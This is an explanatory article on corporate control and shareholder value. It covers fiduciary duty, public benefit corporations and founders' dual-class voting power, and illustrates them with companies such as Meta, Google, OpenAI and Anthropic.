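# Shareholder value, wealthy founders and the control of technology and AI companies

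## How control of a company is divided

Corporate control is the power to decide what a company builds, which risks it takes and where its profit goes. United States company law divides that power among shareholders, directors and executives, but gives each company a lot of freedom to change the division. Large technology companies have used this freedom heavily. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, one founder can outvote all the other shareholders combined. At OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers, bodies not chosen by investors appoint most or all of the directors. People disagree about which of these arrangements is best and whom a company should benefit. The disagreement has sharpened now that a few of these companies build AI systems that affect people who aren't shareholders.

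### Shares, directors and executives

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally gives its holder a vote and a claim on profit, which reaches the holder as a dividend or as a rise in the share's price. Shareholders elect a board of directors and approve or reject a few large decisions, such as a merger. The board sets priorities and hires, pays and, if necessary, dismisses the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day with the other executives.

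A company can issue shares whose voting power doesn't match their claim on profit. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, in shares that have no vote on general matters. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profit. Companies more commonly use dual-class shares, meaning two or more kinds of share with different numbers of votes. Founders typically keep a class with ten votes a share and sell the public a class with one.

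A founder who does this can own a modest part of the company and still be its controlling shareholder, the person or group with enough votes to decide what shareholders decide, whatever the others want. Everybody else is a minority shareholder. (The word misleads a little, since the minority may own most of the company.)

Most companies start private, and their shares change hands only by private agreement. Listing on a stock exchange, usually through an initial public offering, lets anyone with the money buy shares. Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Of the 980 million shares on sale, the company sold about 956 million and existing holders sold 24 million. The sale raised roughly $79 billion for Anthropic, before fees, and $2 billion for those holders. The buyers can now trade their shares, but Anthropic receives no money from those trades.

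Listing also obliges a company to publish a prospectus and then regular audited accounts, and to follow the exchange's own rules, for instance that independent directors make up most of the board. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, exempts a company from some of these rules if one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and now the owner of his AI developer xAI, and Anthropic both qualify as such "controlled companies". The exemption removes protections where outside shareholders already have the least say, though independent directors protect them less anyway when one person can vote those directors out.

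### What directors owe to shareholders

Directors and controlling shareholders owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. Loyalty is the more demanding of the two requirements. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, illustrates it with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case about two men who joined forces to lease and develop a property. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a better deal. Salmon took it without telling Meinhard, and the court held that he had breached his duty. A director similarly breaches the duty of loyalty by quietly taking for herself an opportunity that belongs to the company.

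It is much less obvious that loyalty to shareholders means making them as much money as possible. Shareholder value is the norm that directors should run a company to maximize the financial worth of its shares. The argument that this norm is law as well as custom rests mostly on two court cases.

The Michigan Supreme Court decided the older case, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, in 1919. Henry Ford owned 58 percent of a company with an enormous cash surplus. In 1916 he stopped paying special dividends. He wanted to cut the price of his cars, build a huge new plant and employ more men, and he testified that he meant to spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as he could. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10 percent and had begun making cars of their own, sued. The court ordered Ford to pay out about $19 million and declared that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit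 of the stockholders". But it refused to stop the new plant, conceding that judges are not business experts. Ford bought out every other shareholder later that year, so the minority gained no lasting power from the ruling.

The Delaware Court of Chancery decided *eBay v. Newmark* in 2010. Its rulings matter most here because a majority of large American companies are Delaware corporations. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a classified advertising website where most advertisements were free. The auction company eBay owned 28.4 percent of craigslist and had launched a competing site. The two men adopted a "poison pill" to keep eBay from ever gaining control. This kind of plan lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if an outsider buys beyond a set limit. They said the plan protected craigslist's culture of public service, but Chancellor William Chandler struck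 it down. He reasoned that directors who have chosen the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its shareholders, and may not defend a policy that openly aims to avoid doing so. He did not order craigslist to start charging for its free advertisements, and the company went on much as before.

Scholars still disagree about how much these rulings prove. Lynn Stout, a law professor, urged her colleagues in a 2008 article to stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*. She read it as a case about a majority owner squeezing a minority, and argued that the outcome did not depend on the famous sentence about profit. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, rejected this view in 2015, arguing that under Delaware law directors may look after workers or customers only as a means to the shareholders' good. Strine describes Delaware doctrine more accurately, but because of a further rule, Stout's side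 is closer to what happens in practice.

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a decision on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who wants a judge to review the merits of the decision must first rebut that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal stake or were grossly careless. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because its president would not install lights for night games, which every other major-league team played. The president allegedly thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighborhood. The Illinois court dismissed the case because a run-down neighborhood might hurt the team in the long run.

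Almost any generous act by a company can be defended as good for shareholders in the long run. Ford and Newmark lost because they declined to make that argument. A board with competent lawyers will make it, so lawsuits are a poor way to force a company to seek profit.

### Votes, takeovers and pay

Companies still pursue profit vigorously, mostly because of pressure from outside the courts. The clearest source of that pressure is the board election. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund that owned about 0.02 percent of the oil company ExxonMobil, argued that the company was wasting its shareholders' money and neglecting the shift away from oil. Its candidates won three board seats because much larger funds voted for them, and directors at other companies took notice.

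Takeovers work through the share price. If managers run a company badly, or for some purpose its shareholders do not share, its shares trade for less than they could be worth in other hands. A bidder can then buy a majority, replace the board and keep the difference. Twitter had ordinary shares with one vote each when Musk offered $44 billion for it in 2022. The directors put up a poison pill, looked for something better, and accepted within two weeks. Many of them had misgivings about what he would do with the service, by most accounts, but the price was well above what the shares had fetched before he began buying, and the price settled it. (Twitter, now X, has since passed through xAI into SpaceX.)

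Boards of large American companies pay their chief executives mainly in shares and options to buy shares, so when the share price falls, the executives lose money along with the owners. Employees of technology companies often hold shares too.

Nobody can win a board election or take over a company without the consent of its controlling shareholder, so neither threat constrains him. His own wealth still does, if he keeps most of it in the company, as do any limits set by fiduciary duty. Share-based pay gives executives and staff a reason to pursue profit even at a company whose directors answer to a mission.

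### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, three years after the craigslist ruling. It is a for-profit company whose directors are required by statute to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit written into its charter (its founding legal document). Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity in the long term, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and its charter purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits everyone.

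Directors need not put any of the three interests first. At least every two years they must report to shareholders on how they have pursued the benefit, but the statute does not require them to publish the report or to let an outsider check it.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if they own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company. For a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less. jeanne-s (2026), in a guide to how the two AI companies work, points out that the only people who can enforce the mission usually gain when the company neglects it.

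The value of the required stake varies between companies, so that objection applies less to some than to others. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, which a small foundation or a group of employees could hold. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders would need 2 percent. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the shares held by the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors were worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025. If those shares were the 26 percent it received in the restructuring two months earlier, a 2 percent stake was worth roughly $11 billion.

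Winning a suit over how directors balanced these interests is harder than bringing one. If the directors were informed and had no personal stake, their decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. In practice, according to jeanne-s, a plaintiff must show that the board either effectively ignored one of the three interests or made a trade-off no rational person would make. Even then, the directors will rarely owe damages, because the statute lets companies shield them. Latsonas found in August 2026 that Delaware's courts had still not defined what the balance requires. Greg Curtis heads the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company that is a public benefit corporation. He told Latsonas that the form can turn into "greenwashing" and that its several aims help boards avoid scrutiny.

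Latsonas also argues that Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue. That power has its strongest legal basis at OpenAI, because a nonprofit controls the company and attorneys general have long supervised nonprofits. In 2025, Delaware's attorney general used her leverage to obtain a stricter rule than the statute's. The rule bars OpenAI's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

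For other decisions, and at other companies, the form mostly permits a board to put its mission ahead of money rather than requiring it to. A board that turned down money for the sake of its mission would have the defense that Newmark and Buckmaster lacked, but it would also face little legal risk if it took the money.

### Who controls seven technology and AI companies

Because the courts leave so much to directors, it matters a great deal who chooses them. The table shows how control was divided in early December 2026. The Anthropic row draws on the company's filing and on Zinner, and the SpaceX row on SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Vote shares for the four older companies are rounded from their 2025 proxy statements, the documents companies send out before shareholder votes, and may have shifted slightly since then as founders sold or gave away shares.

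| Company | Who elects the board | Who holds most votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | Holders of voting shares, some with ten votes a share | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half between them |
| Amazon | All shareholders, one vote a share | Nobody has a majority; founder Jeff Bezos has roughly a tenth |
| Microsoft | All shareholders, one vote a share | Nobody has a majority; the largest holders are fund managers |
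| Meta | All shareholders, some with ten votes a share | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Holders of ten-vote shares elect a majority; all shareholders elect the rest | Founder Elon Musk, with about 82% |
| OpenAI (unlisted) | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | No majority owner; after the 2025 restructuring Microsoft had about 27% of the shares and the Foundation 26% |
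| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the general shareholder vote elects three | The co-founders' joint company, with 50.1% of the general vote |

The rows for OpenAI and SpaceX are less settled than they look. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI's directors, but accounts differ on who can remove them. Transformer reported that Delaware's attorney general described that power as the Foundation's alone, while Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, calls it non-exclusive. If investors could dismiss directors, the directors would have reason to listen to them. SpaceX may soon merge with Tesla, Musk's car company. *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026) cites a late November report in The Wall Street Journal that the two could agree terms by the end of the year, though holders of half of all Tesla's shares would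 have to approve.

There are four competing views of who should control a company: investors, founders, mission guardians or public authorities. Investors put up the money and can replace managers who waste it. Microsoft and Amazon come closest to this model. Founders control Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet, on the theory that the person who built the company will look further ahead than the market does. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried mission guardians, who are not chosen by investors and may put the company's stated mission above profit. Anthropic divides control between guardians, who choose most of the board, and founders, who hold most of the remaining votes. Public authorities can exercise control through regulators, courts and attorneys general, or through state ownership. No government has the right to choose a director at any of the seven companies.

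## The case for running companies for their shareholders

The main defenses of shareholder value start from a worry about executives who control other people's money and answer to nobody for how they use it. These defenses do not depend on shareholders being more deserving than workers or customers. Employees, lenders and suppliers have contracts that fix what a company owes them. Shareholders get whatever is left, which may be nothing, so they have a lot to lose from bad management.

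### Whose money an executive spends

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) treated the executive as an employee hired to run the business as its owners wish. They usually want to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom, though Friedman allowed that some owners, such as the founders of a hospital, might want something else. If an executive cuts pollution further than either the law or the company's own interest requires, shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages. Any of them could have given the same money to the same cause, so Friedman argued that the executive makes a difference only if he spends it in a way they would not have chosen.

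Friedman argued that an executive who spends shareholders' money on public purposes is in effect imposing taxation without representation. Shareholders choose an executive to act as their agent. If he taxes and spends for the public instead, he has become a civil servant, and the public should choose him. Friedman thought he would probably do the job badly too, because running a company doesn't prepare him to judge whether holding down one price will slow inflation or just cause a shortage. Some people thought such problems were too urgent to wait for legislation. Friedman answered that they had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and were trying to get their way without one.

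None of this applies to someone who spends his own money, and Friedman did not object to a sole proprietor running his business for any purpose he liked. So it matters how much of the company the person in charge owns. When Henry Ford cut the price of his cars for the public's benefit, he bore 58 cents of every dollar of lost profit, and the Dodges and the other minority shareholders bore the rest. A founder who keeps control through dual-class shares may bear a far smaller share of any lost profit.

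### Agency costs and spare cash

Friedman wrote about an executive with good intentions. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analyzed managers who spend shareholders' money on things they themselves enjoy. An agency cost, in their sense, is the loss owners bear because managers pursue their own aims.

If a manager who owns 5 percent of a company wastes $100 million on a grand new headquarters, he bears $5 million of the loss and the other shareholders bear $95 million. If the comfort and prestige are worth $6 million to him, he comes out $1 million ahead, so he builds it. More generally, a manager who owns a fraction *a* of the shares gains from wasting *C* whenever his private benefit *B* is greater than *a* × *C*, but the spending creates value overall only if *B* is greater than *C*. At 5 percent ownership, he therefore gains from any $100 million project of this kind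 that gives him a private benefit of between $5 million and $100 million, even though all of them destroy value. At 50 percent, the range shrinks to between $50 million and $100 million, and a sole owner has no reason to choose a project that destroys value.

Jensen and Meckling argued that a founder who sells shares bears the cost of her own later waste, because buyers expect it and pay less. Suppose she owns all of a company worth $1 billion and sells 95 percent of it. Buyers who trusted her not to build the headquarters would pay $950 million. Buyers who expect her to build it value the company at $900 million and pay $855 million. She keeps shares worth $45 million and a headquarters worth $6 million to her, so she ends up with $906 million instead of $1 billion. She would therefore be willing to spend a few million dollars on auditors and independent directors if that convinced buyers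 she wouldn't build it. Jensen and Meckling counted such spending as part of the agency cost, along with any waste that remains.

Investors who expect a founder to waste company money pay less for low-vote shares, which weakens the complaint that founder control cheats them. But they may guess wrong, and a founder's tastes can become more expensive over thirty years.

Jensen extended the argument in a 1986 article about what he called free cash flow, the cash a company has left after paying for every project expected to earn more than the cost of funding it. Suppose a company has $10 billion in cash and good uses for $6 billion. Its shareholders could earn 8 percent a year elsewhere at similar risk, but its managers put the spare $4 billion into projects that earn 4 percent. Those projects bring in $160 million a year, which at 8 percent is worth only $2 billion, so the investment has lost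 half its value. Jensen thought managers do this because running a bigger company brings them more power and higher pay. His main example was the oil industry. After prices soared in the 1970s, oil companies kept exploring at a loss and bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores, and Exxon went into office equipment.

Jensen's remedy was to take the cash out of managers' hands. Dividends do this, and debt does it more reliably, because a board can cut a dividend but has to pay its lenders. Managers who want to build something large must then persuade investors to fund it. But outsiders can't easily tell wasted cash from a long-term investment that will pay off, and admirers of founders think investors often guess wrong. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), Jensen thought that people's conflicting interests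 always impose costs, and that different activities need different forms of organization to keep those costs down.

### Directors who answer to everyone

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, dropped its old position that companies exist mainly for their shareholders. Its members promised instead to deliver value to all "stakeholders", a term that also covers employees, customers, suppliers and communities. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), the legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita doubted that these groups would gain anything. They want strong protection for these groups but think such a promise is a bad way to get it.

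They found that most of the chief executives had signed without asking their boards, which would be odd if the executives expected to run their companies differently. Many of the companies revised their governance guidelines in the following year, but the signatories' guidelines mostly still put shareholders first.

The deeper problem is that directors who promise to serve everybody must still choose between groups whose interests conflict. Closing an old plant may hurt its workers and their town while lowering prices for customers and raising profit. Bebchuk and Tallarita complain that supporters of stakeholder governance rarely explain how to weigh one group's loss against another's gain, or even who counts as a stakeholder. This leaves both questions to the directors. A director can then defend either decision by pointing to a different group, so shareholders lose an agreed measure of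 her performance, and no other group gains the power to dismiss her.

Bebchuk and Tallarita expect directors to use this freedom mostly for themselves. Shareholders still elect directors, and shares still make up much of directors' pay, so directors have little reason to help workers at shareholders' expense. But directors get a new excuse for poor results, and legislators get a reason to put off real protection. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when executives asked many states to let boards resist takeovers for the sake of employees and other groups, and the states agreed. Roe (2026) recalls in *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed* that the executives fended off the bidders and then did little for the employees.

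If pay and elections tie directors so tightly to shareholders that they won't help workers, it isn't clear how a vague promise would free them to slack off. This objection applies less to directors whom investors don't choose. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call the mission guardians of OpenAI and Anthropic "agents without principals". They argue that benefiting humanity is such an open-ended goal that a company cannot design a pay package that rewards people for pursuing it.

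### Leaving harm to the government

When a factory poisons a river, the company's accounts don't include the harm to people downstream. Friedman left such problems to government, and so do Bebchuk and Tallarita, who favor carbon taxes and stronger labor and consumer law. A company might, for example, be able to earn $150 million by a dirty method that does $60 million of damage to outsiders, or $100 million by a clean one that does none. After subtracting the damage, the dirty method is worth only $90 million to society as a whole. A $60 million tax on the damage would reduce the company's own earnings from the dirty method to the same $90 million, so even a manager who cared only about profit would choose the clean one. Competitors would face the same tax, so the company wouldn't lose business to less scrupulous ones.

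But the company would be $50 million better off without the tax, so a manager who maximizes the value of its shares should be willing to spend up to $50 million on lobbying if that would stop it. He would then be relying on government to deal with the harm while paying to prevent it from doing so.

Friedman's article doesn't discuss lobbying. It tells companies to stay within the "rules of the game", which he described as open and free competition without deception or fraud. One could stretch that to forbid lobbying for protection from rivals. It is harder to stretch it to an honest campaign against a pollution tax. Roe blames the oil industry in part for the lack of an American carbon tax, though drivers opposed one as well. He cites an estimate that the average family would pay no more than a hundredth of what carbon emissions cost society. (Wealthy founders also have political money of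 their own.)

So the defense of shareholder value needs a further rule, that companies must not spend money to weaken the protection of people outside the company. Following it would cost shareholders profit, and Friedman denied that executives may impose that cost on their own authority. Without this rule, leaving that protection to the government is good advice only where the government can resist the companies it regulates.

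### Harms that dividends cannot repair

Hart and Zingales (2017) make the most important objection in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, partly because they accept so much of the case. They agree that many public companies should serve their shareholders, but deny that this means maximizing the share price. Shareholders are mostly ordinary people who invest directly or through funds, and many of them pay extra for fair trade coffee or an electric car. A shareholder who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage would presumably want a company she partly owns to do the same.

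Friedman would answer that the company should make money and the shareholder can spend her dividends on good causes. Hart and Zingales think he is right about charity, because a dollar does as much good from her as from the company. Some harms, though, are inseparable from the business, such as Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. A shareholder could give her part of the profit to a gun control campaign, but that may well achieve less than if Walmart didn't sell the magazines.

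Suppose the shareholders of the company with the clean and dirty methods could repair the $60 million of damage for $20 million. They should then let it use the dirty method, pay for the repair and keep $130 million. If repair would cost more than $50 million, or nobody knows how to do it, avoiding the damage is cheaper, and only the company can avoid it.

Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such choices. Suppose the clean option earns $100 million, while the dirty one earns $150 million but does $60 million of harm to strangers. A shareholder who counts each dollar of harm as some fraction of a dollar of profit would prefer the clean option only if that fraction exceeded five-sixths. Many decent people would not give strangers that much weight. But if the harm were $500 million, the fraction would only have to exceed one-tenth. Share price and shareholder welfare therefore differ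 most where a company can do enormous damage for a modest gain.

### How a clean company turns dirty

A company may not stay clean even if nearly all its shareholders want it to. Suppose it has a million shares, each worth $100 under the clean method and $150 under the dirty one. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for each share and says that if he gets more than half of them, he will switch to the dirty method and force out the remaining shareholders at $110. The table shows what one small shareholder has per share in each case.

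| | The bid succeeds | The bid fails |
|---|---|---|
| She sells | $120 | $120, and she can buy back at $100 |
| She keeps her share | $110 | A share worth $100 |

Selling is better for her in both columns. She might have moral objections, but with a million shares outstanding, her decision will almost certainly not determine the outcome, so she hardly feels responsible for it. Everybody else reasons the same way, and the bid succeeds. The shareholders gain $20 million and the bidder $30 million, while outsiders suffer $60 million of damage. In a vote, she would have asked which outcome she wanted if hers were the deciding vote, and might have chosen the clean option.

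Nobody has a similar incentive to do the reverse. A public-spirited bidder who bought the dirty company for $150 million and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100 million. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift", the tendency of companies to shed social commitments under market pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

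Hart and Zingales point out that the example no longer describes current takeovers. Delaware's courts have made it difficult to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and poison pills in effect require a bidder to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues anyway, because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximize share value.

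### Whether the law demands profit

After raising the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, Martin Shkreli, the chief executive of the drug company Turing, said that Delaware law obliged him to maximize his shareholders' return. Hart and Zingales reply that he could safely have justified leaving the price alone by saying that an increase would ruin the company's reputation, which it did.

Lynn Stout, who had wanted law schools to stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*, made a broader case against shareholder value theory in her 2012 book *The Shareholder Value Myth*. She argued that shareholders own shares, while the company is a legal person that owns itself, and that the business judgment rule lets its directors pursue any lawful purpose. She also argued that shareholders have no single interest to maximize. A worker saving for retirement in thirty years and a hedge fund that will sell next month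 want different things, and many investors care what their companies do to other people. In her view, the theory treats them all as "impatient, opportunistic, self-destructive, and psychopathically indifferent to others' welfare".

However, directors' legal freedom is a weak reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita, who fear what directors will do when nobody can hold them to a standard. If Stout read the law correctly, judges will not enforce one either.

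### What happened when investors pushed

Friedman already knew of Hart and Zingales's remedy, the shareholder vote. Activists were campaigning at General Motors at the time, and he objected that some shareholders were making others contribute to their causes. If holders of 51 percent of the shares vote for the clean method in the example, the holders of the other 49 percent lose about $25 million they wanted to keep. They can't avoid the loss by selling afterwards, because the price will already have fallen. Hart and Zingales grant that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, maximizing market value might be the better compromise.

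Regulators have also kept many such questions off the ballot. In 1951 a federal court let the Greyhound bus company exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses, on the grounds that social questions were not a proper subject for shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later relaxed its position on major policy issues. In November 2025 it stopped advising companies on which proposals they could exclude. According to *The Great Corporate Governance Realignment* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, the SEC also said it would not object to an exclusion if the company claimed a reasonable basis for it.

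The biggest test of investor pressure took place before that change. BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager, oversees more than $10 trillion. From the late 2010s its chief executive, Larry Fink, urged companies to confront climate change and diversify their workforces, partly because governments were failing to act. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) noted a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on such issues. Roe reports that the share of environmental and social proposals that BlackRock supported then fell from more than 45 percent in 2020–2021 to 4 percent in 2023–2024. Some of the fall occurred because the proposals had become more numerous and more often hostile to social goals. But support from all shareholders only halved over the period, while BlackRock's fell by nine-tenths.

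Roe attributes the retreat to politics. Republican-led states withdrew pension money from BlackRock, and several sued. The fund manager Vanguard later settled with a group of states for $29.5 million and agreed not to press companies to cut their carbon emissions. BlackRock grew bolder in Donald Trump's first term and backed down under Joe Biden, so who was president doesn't easily explain the timing. Roe argues that investors had misread why Congress did nothing. Private pressure can substitute for a law when a legislature is merely paralyzed, but an industry or voters who are blocking a law will also attack anyone who tries to get the same result through companies, as soon as the attempt starts to work.

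That is a serious problem for Hart and Zingales, who had called action by companies a reasonable substitute where political change is hard to achieve. But it doesn't refute them entirely, because fund managers mostly decided for themselves what their savers wanted, whereas Hart and Zingales would have asked the savers. Roe also thinks shareholders could still succeed on matters where no powerful group opposes them, such as some toxic emissions.

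Roe largely agrees with Bebchuk and Tallarita that legislation, however difficult, is the only realistic way to reach most of these goals. But his argument doesn't support Friedman any more than it supports the activists, because keeping companies out of social policy is itself a social policy, and it lasts only as long as voters and legislators are content with it.

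## The case for control by founders

Jensen's remedy for wasted cash was to make managers raise money from investors. But this can stop good projects that investors reject by mistake. Many founders of technology companies think their best ideas look like waste for years, so they want enough votes to keep going when shareholders lose patience.

### What Google and Facebook told investors

Before Google listed in August 2004, Larry Page warned buyers that they would have little say in the company. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, he argued that outside pressure too often tempts companies to give up long-term opportunities to meet quarterly forecasts. He and Sergey Brin tried to look three to five years ahead and were willing to fund a project with a 10 percent chance of earning a billion dollars. Such a project earns $100 million on average, so it is worth funding if it costs less. But nine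 in ten such projects fail, and shareholders may dismiss a manager before one succeeds if they have the power to do so.

When Google went public, it sold shares with one vote each, while many existing holders kept shares with ten. After the listing, Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, were to have 37.6 percent of the votes, and all executives and directors together 61.4 percent. Page pointed out that The New York Times and The Washington Post had similar structures, which observers credited with protecting serious reporting when profits dipped. The founders defended the arrangement again in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, citing the company's phone operating system, Android, which had taken more than three years to reach its first handset and another three to catch on.

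Page also argued that Google had a responsibility to give the world unbiased information, and that founder control would help it do so. Patient investment makes shareholders richer in the end if the founder is right, but refusing to let advertisers influence search results may make them poorer, so investors have to trust the founder's conscience as well as his judgment. Page expected good behavior to pay in the long run, though he admitted that his long-term focus might be the wrong strategy.

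Zuckerberg (2012), in *Facebook IPO*, similarly told prospective shareholders that he had built Facebook "to accomplish a social mission", and that he cared about making money mostly because a valuable company was the best way to accomplish it. According to IR Impact's *Facebook keeps shareholders at bay*, he had 28.4 percent of the shares and 56.9 percent of the votes. That majority depended on both his own ten-vote shares and those of several other early shareholders, who had agreed to let him vote theirs.

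### A vision investors cannot check

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Goshen and Hamdani, is the most careful defense of founder control. It says an entrepreneur has an idiosyncratic vision if she sincerely believes that her strategy will earn more than the ordinary market return and outsiders can't fully observe or verify her reasons. Competitors might copy the idea if she explained it, or she may have little to show except her conviction. If she is right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares, whereas only the manager enjoys the grand headquarters in Jensen and Meckling's argument.

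The disagreement is likely to be worst after a setback. Suppose a product is two years late and the founder wants another $1 billion for it. She thinks it has a 20 percent chance of bringing in $10 billion, so on her estimate continuing is worth $1 billion more than it costs. Investors put the chance at 5 percent, which means an expected loss of $500 million. Both sides want the company to make as much money as possible. But a founder who knew the product would fail would also ask for more time, so investors have little reason to trust her assurances. The two sides also could not have written a contract at the start that covered every such case, so the decision falls to whoever has control.

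Investors controlled Henry Ford's first car company. They wanted to start selling while he wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually shut the company down. At his second company, investors replaced him with Henry Leland. Ford insisted on control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became one of the great successes of business history. Goshen and Hamdani also mention Steve Jobs, who left Apple in 1985 after its board rejected his plan for selling more Macintosh office products.

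They don't claim that the founder is always right, and their own example counts against that idea. Leland renamed Ford's second company Cadillac and did very well with the car Ford had designed, so the investors had little reason to regret removing Ford.

Founder control affects a company's decisions only when investors would have overruled the founder. Its value to shareholders therefore depends on how often founders are right in those disagreements, which is much harder to judge than whether they are talented. Many of the famous successes of founder-controlled companies are weak evidence on this question, because investors would have backed the founder anyway.

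Goshen and Hamdani rate the risk of agency costs at dual-class companies as high. They prefer a founder who owns a controlling block of ordinary shares and so bears much of the loss from any mistake. Their theory supports control by a founder with 60 percent of the shares more strongly than control by one with 10 percent. But they recognize that a company may need so much capital that no founder could afford a majority of the shares. Investors who believe in the founder may then accept dual-class shares in order to invest.

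### How little a founder needs to own

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of the company in ten-vote shares and everybody else has one-vote shares. For each share in the company, on average, he has 10*s* votes and the others have 1 − *s*. His part of the total vote is therefore

10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the company has a majority of the votes when 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*. This means he needs more than 1/11 of the company, or about 9.1 percent. With 20 percent he has 71 percent of the votes. More generally, a founder whose shares carry *k* votes each needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the company.

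At first he may need more than that, because early investors and employees usually have ten-vote shares as well. But those shares typically turn into one-vote shares when their owners sell. If the founder has 10 percent of the company and other early holders have 40 percent, all in ten-vote shares, and the public has the remaining 50 percent in one-vote shares, the founder has only 18 percent of the votes. Once the other early holders have sold everything to the public, he has 53 percent, without having bought any shares. Page told Google's investors to expect this kind of increase as shares changed hands.

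Other arrangements let founders keep control with far less than one eleventh of the shares. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2018) examined 122 dual-class companies with a controlling shareholder, drawn from an index of about 3,000 large American companies. Of these, 43 percent gave the controller ten votes a share and 8 percent gave more. Another 19 percent gave the public no votes, and 25 percent wrote the controller's power directly into the charter. Ford's charter, for example, guarantees the founding family 40 percent of the votes, though by 2015 the family owned less than 2 percent of the shares. When Snap, the owner of Snapchat, listed in 2017, its two founders each owned about 18 percent of the shares. Each could sell down to 1.4 percent and the two would still control the company.

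Anthropic's founders' share goes further in this respect. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder could give away 98 percent of their other shares and still have a say over the company.

### Fading skill and shrinking stakes

The main criticism of founder control is that the founder may be the best person to run the company when it lists but not decades later. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) gives the example of Viacom, a media company that adopted dual-class shares in 1990 that kept Sumner Redstone in control. He was one of the most successful people in Hollywood, and investors had good reason to want him in charge. By 2016 he was ninety-three. A lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak coherently, and in a deposition he did not respond when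 asked for the family name he was born with. Public investors owned about 90 percent of Viacom but could do nothing about it. The parties settled before a court ruled on his competence. Snap's founders were twenty-six and twenty-eight when it listed, so they might be in control for fifty years.

Meanwhile a founder's stake tends to shrink, since most founders eventually want to spread their wealth or give some of it away. In 2016 Facebook's board proposed to issue two new non-voting shares for every existing share. Stretch (2016), in *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term*, explained that this would let Zuckerberg pursue his plan to give away 99 percent of his shares over his lifetime while the company kept to his long-term vision. Stretch was Facebook's general counsel. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's calculation, Zuckerberg could have sold two-thirds of his shares, leaving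 him with about 4 percent of the company, without losing control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017. (Bebchuk submitted an expert report in that lawsuit.)

As with any agency cost, a smaller stake makes wasteful decisions more tempting, and Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that the danger grows at an increasing rate as the founder sells shares. If a decision is worth $100 million to him personally, cutting his stake from 30 percent to 25 percent raises the loss to the company he would tolerate by about $67 million, to $400 million. Cutting it from 10 percent to 5 percent raises that loss by $1 billion, to $2 billion.

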